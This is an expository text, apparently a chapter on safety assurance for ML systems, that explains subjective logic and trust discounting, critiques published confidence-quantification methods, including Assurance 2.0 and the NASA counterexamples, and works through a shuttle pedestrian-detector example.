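### Opinions with room for doubt

Assurance claim points do not produce a figure for the whole argument. Several methods try to supply one. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein count how many of the identified doubts engineers have eliminated. If they have eliminated three of five, the confidence is 3/5, which indicates relative strength and not a 60% probability. Other methods use Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer belief functions. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, builds on Dempster-Shafer theory and represents an opinion about a true-or-false statement with four numbers:

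- belief, b, the weight of evidence that the statement is true;
- disbelief, d, the weight of evidence that it is false;
- uncertainty, u, the weight that the evidence leaves uncommitted;
- the base rate, a, the probability that somebody would give the statement without any evidence.

The first three add up to 1. An assessor with r observations for the statement and s against it can calculate them as follows:

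b = r/(r + s + W),  d = s/(r + s + W),  u = W/(r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, usually 2, which determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. The expected probability that the statement is true is b + a·u. When W is 2 and the base rate a is 0.5, this gives the same answer as a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior.

Subjective logic can also combine opinions. In trust discounting, one opinion concerns the statement and another concerns the source of the evidence for it. If t is the belief that the source is trustworthy, the discounted opinion is:

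b′ = t·b,  d′ = t·d,  u′ = (1 − t) + t·u

Any lack of trust in the source therefore becomes uncertainty about the statement.

### Whether single figures overstate performance

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, used trust discounting to test whether common metrics overstate a model's performance. They trained a neural network on German traffic signs and examined how well it recognised construction-site signs. The network recognised 470 of the 480 images of these signs in the test set, so its recall, the share of the signs present that it recognised, was 98%.

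As an opinion, this is 0.975 belief, 0.021 disbelief and 0.004 uncertainty. Herd and Burton report a 95% interval of 0.956–0.991 for the recall. They then discounted this opinion by a second one about the network's calibration, based on the mean squared error of its stated probabilities. This widened the interval to 0.94–0.994. Finally, they discounted it by several assumed values for the test set's coverage, the share of specified combinations of conditions, such as night with fog, that appear in the data. At 90% coverage, the lower end of the interval fell to 0.70. They conclude that single figures are too optimistic and that a safety engineer should assume a recall of at most 94%.

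The experiment does not show that 98% was too high, because it did not compare that estimate with the network's recall on the road. The lower end of an interval is always below the estimate, and trust discounting can only add uncertainty, so the method would have widened the interval for any network. Herd and Burton acknowledge that somebody still has to test how well their distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

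The discount for calibration is also hard to justify. The stated reason is that poor calibration can lead to wrong classifications and so bias the recall, but the ten missed signs already include any such errors. Developers could raise the discounted recall with temperature scaling, which does not change the predicted labels, so the network would still miss the same ten signs.

Some of the printed figures need correcting. With 470 successes and 10 failures, the 95% interval is 0.962 to 0.989, but the published limits fit a 99% interval. The paper gives the uncertainty of the calibration opinion as 0.0002, but its own formula gives 2/482, or about 0.004. With that value, the uncertainty after discounting is about 0.013 instead of 0.01. These corrections do not affect the method.

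### The shuttle's data as an opinion

The same formulas apply to the statement "the detector will detect the next pedestrian". With 9,992 detections, 8 misses and a prior weight of 2, the opinion is 0.9990 belief, 0.0008 disbelief and 0.0002 uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected miss rate is 0.0008 + 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0009, as in the earlier Bayesian calculation.

Now suppose that the assessor's belief that the test set is trustworthy is 0.9. Discounting gives:

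b′ = 0.9 × 0.9990 = 0.8991

d′ = 0.9 × 0.0008 = 0.0007

u′ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0002 = 0.1002

The expected miss rate is now 0.0007 + 0.5 × 0.1002, or about 5.1%, which is more than 60 times the measured rate. Nearly all of it comes from the base rate, which assumes that wherever the test set cannot be trusted, the detector misses every second pedestrian. Other assumptions give very different answers:

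| Miss rate assumed in the absence of evidence | Expected miss rate after discounting |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.0017 |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 |

The shuttle meets the town's limit only if the assumed rate is below about 0.0028. The number of encounters now hardly matters, because ten times as many with the same share of misses would still give an expected miss rate of 5.1%. An opinion with an uncertainty of 0.10 represents only as much evidence as 18 encounters, so a modest doubt about the test set has removed almost all the evidence from the 10,000 encounters tested.

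Herd and Burton omit the base rate from their printed opinions because they consider it irrelevant to their analysis. This is reasonable when the uncertainty is 0.004, but not when 90% coverage raises it to about 0.1.

Estimating the miss rate for a specific flaw in the test set would be more informative. If the most likely flaw is the winter mix of encounters, for which the earlier estimate was about 0.002, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.0009 + 0.1 × 0.002, or about 0.0010, which is almost exactly the town's limit. The 0.9 is still a guess, but the two miss rates come from evidence that somebody can check.

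### Counterexamples to quantified confidence

Trust discounting lets one doubtful link outweigh a large amount of evidence. Many other methods have the opposite fault of hiding the doubtful link. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve techniques. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or related approaches such as Jøsang's opinions, and one uses weighted averages.

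Where a technique came with a worked example, they tried to reproduce it, then looked for a variant that gave an implausible result. Staying close to the original example made it harder for the technique's creators to object that it had been misapplied. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. The other three may still be flawed, because two had no reproducible example and the third's example was unsuitable for making variants.

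The most worrying counterexamples conceal missing or contrary evidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reduces them to an argument with 20 sub-claims, where confidence is high in 19 and very low in one. Many techniques still give high confidence in the whole argument. Suppose the shuttle's assessor is 99% confident in each of 19 sub-claims and 10% confident that the detector recognises wheelchair users. The average confidence is about 95%, although the argument has failed for wheelchair users.

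Other counterexamples depend on how finely the argument is divided. If one sub-claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten narrower sub-claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Counting eliminated doubts has the same problem. If three of five doubts have been eliminated, splitting one of those three into four raises the fraction from 3/5 to 6/8.

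A technique's result can also barely change when a crucial input changes. In a Bayesian-network method by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, an assessor states how confident she is in the list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered this confidence from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.996% to 86.404%.

They also looked for evidence that the techniques work, and found empirical studies for only two. In one, by Cyra and Górski, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's results typically differed from a student's rating by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as a student's two ratings of the same argument differed from each other. But the researchers had used the same ratings to set the technique's parameters. In the other study, by Nair and co-authors, 21 safety experts watched a presentation and answered questions.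 Thirteen agreed that the technique would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. These answers record the experts' expectations and don't measure the technique's accuracy.

A counterexample proves that a technique is sometimes wrong, but not that it is worse than an expert's unaided judgement, which can also be wrong. Graydon and Holloway accept this, but they put the burden of proof on a technique's proponents and say that only controlled experiments or historical studies could settle the comparison. Until it is settled, they advise against recommending the techniques' confidence figures as part of the basis for deciding whether a critical system may enter service. The advice is sound because an assessor who sees a plausible figure for the whole argument could be less inclined to look for the one sub-claim that fails.

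### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby defend the use of quantified confidence in Assurance 2.0, their method for safety cases, on the grounds that assessors calculate it last. Assessors must first establish that the argument is logically sound, so that each claim follows from its sub-claims. They must also look for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might be wrong, and either resolve each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Assessors would never get as far as calculating confidence in the argument with 20 sub-claims, because they could not accept a sub-claim as true if they had very little confidence in it.

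Their formulas also depend on why a claim has several sub-claims. In earlier work, they multiplied the confidence in each sub-claim or, more cautiously, subtracted the sum of the doubts from 100%. For 20 sub-claims at 99%, these methods give 82% and 80%, so any large argument looks weak. They no longer recommend either for general use. If the sub-claims cover separate circumstances, such as day and dusk, the new method can take a weighted average. If they address the same concern in different ways, such as testing a program and analysing its code, confidence in the claim can be higher than confidence in the individual sub-claims.

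A step in the argument can also have a "sideclaim", a condition that must hold for the step to be valid. The method multiplies the result by the confidence in this condition. This is a convincing answer to the counterexample with the list of hazards, where confidence in the sub-claims was 90%. Confidence in safety is then 76.5% if confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.009% if confidence in the list is 0.01%.

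Bloomfield and Rushby call the example with the ten narrower sub-claims contrived. They argue that dividing one test campaign into ten parts would leave less evidence for each part and therefore less confidence in it. That is true if the assessor adjusts the figures honestly, but the averaging formula does not require this adjustment.

Their solution to the hidden weak sub-claim also depends more on the assessor than on the formula. Suppose the shuttle's detector must meet its limit both by day and at dusk, and it misses 2 of 9,000 encounters by day and 6 of 1,000 at dusk. With a uniform prior for each condition, the probability that it meets the limit is about 99% by day and 0.01% at dusk. Weighting these by the number of encounters gives 89%, which is the probability that the detector meets the limit in the light conditions of a randomly chosen encounter, but the probability that it meets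 the limit in both is at most 0.01%.

An assessor who follows Assurance 2.0 would reject the claim about dusk and never calculate the 89%. But if the probability at dusk were 60%, it would be less clear whether to accept that claim, and the weighted average would be a reassuring 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the calculation reveals such weak sub-claims so that assessors can investigate them. But assessors will notice them only if they look at the figure for each sub-claim, because the overall figure hides them. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one sub-claim among many.

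They consider Dempster-Shafer theory and Jøsang's opinions unsuitable for Assurance 2.0, because these methods are meant to assess an argument's logic, the evidence against it and its strength all at once. For the shuttle, "the test set represents the service" would be a sideclaim in Assurance 2.0. If the assessor is 90% confident in it, the confidence that the detector meets the town's limit is 0.9 × 67%, or about 60%. This calculation uses no base rate, and a town official can see from it that the main weakness is the 67% from the tests. The expected miss rate of 5.1% suggests instead that the test set is the only problem.

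Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish an assessor's confidence in an argument from probabilities inside the argument, which follow from a cited theory such as Bayesian statistics. The 67% is a probability inside the argument, and the 90% is the assessor's confidence in it, which is a personal judgement. If a safety case reports only their product, 60%, readers cannot tell which of the two further testing could improve.

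### Causal models and repeated reassessment

Calculating confidence in a test set does not improve the test set. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, written for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for ways to reduce uncertainty in assurance arguments. They analyse its causes and identify extensions to conventional safety assurance. They claim only that a combination of these extensions may partly close the gaps.

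Causal models are one way to address the doubts at Dow's levels 3 and 4. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes models of the environment that combine fixed rules, probabilities and causal links. Engineers would use them to trace hazards to their causes, derive safety requirements, verify probabilistic guarantees and monitor the system in service. The aim is to narrow the semantic gap between intention and specification.

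For the shuttle, a causal model could show which test results still apply when conditions change. If the detector misses people at dusk because of low light, winter increases the share of encounters at dusk but leaves the miss rate at dusk at 6 per 1,000, so engineers can calculate the new overall rate. If the cause is instead dark clothing, which more people wear in winter, the miss rate at dusk will also rise and the calculated rate will be too low. The test count alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but engineers could do so by recording people in light and dark coats at the same time of day. A causal model can still omit a cause, so it reduces the uncertainty at level 4 without removing it.

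The other approach is to reassess the argument throughout the system's life. Burton and Herd describe an inner loop, in which developers collect data, train the model, test it and analyse the causes of its failures until the evidence is sufficient. If the evidence remains insufficient, they have to renegotiate the requirements, for instance by adding a second sensor so that the detector can have a lower target. An outer loop begins once the system is in service. New observations may justify a wider operational design domain. They may also contradict an assumption in the safety case, and the operator may then have to restrict the system or withdraw it until a new argument is ready. If the shuttle's logs show in November that 30% of encounters occur at dusk instead of 10%, the operator should suspend the evening service before recalculating anything.

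Reassessment is harder for generative AI. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that an application may depend on another company's language model, which can change without notice. Test counts may then come from a version that is no longer in use. They also note that evaluators often have no agreed right answers and instead compare a system with existing human or automated performance. Without right answers, assessors cannot count the successes and failures used to calculate an opinion in subjective logic, and would have to choose the belief and uncertainty by judgement.
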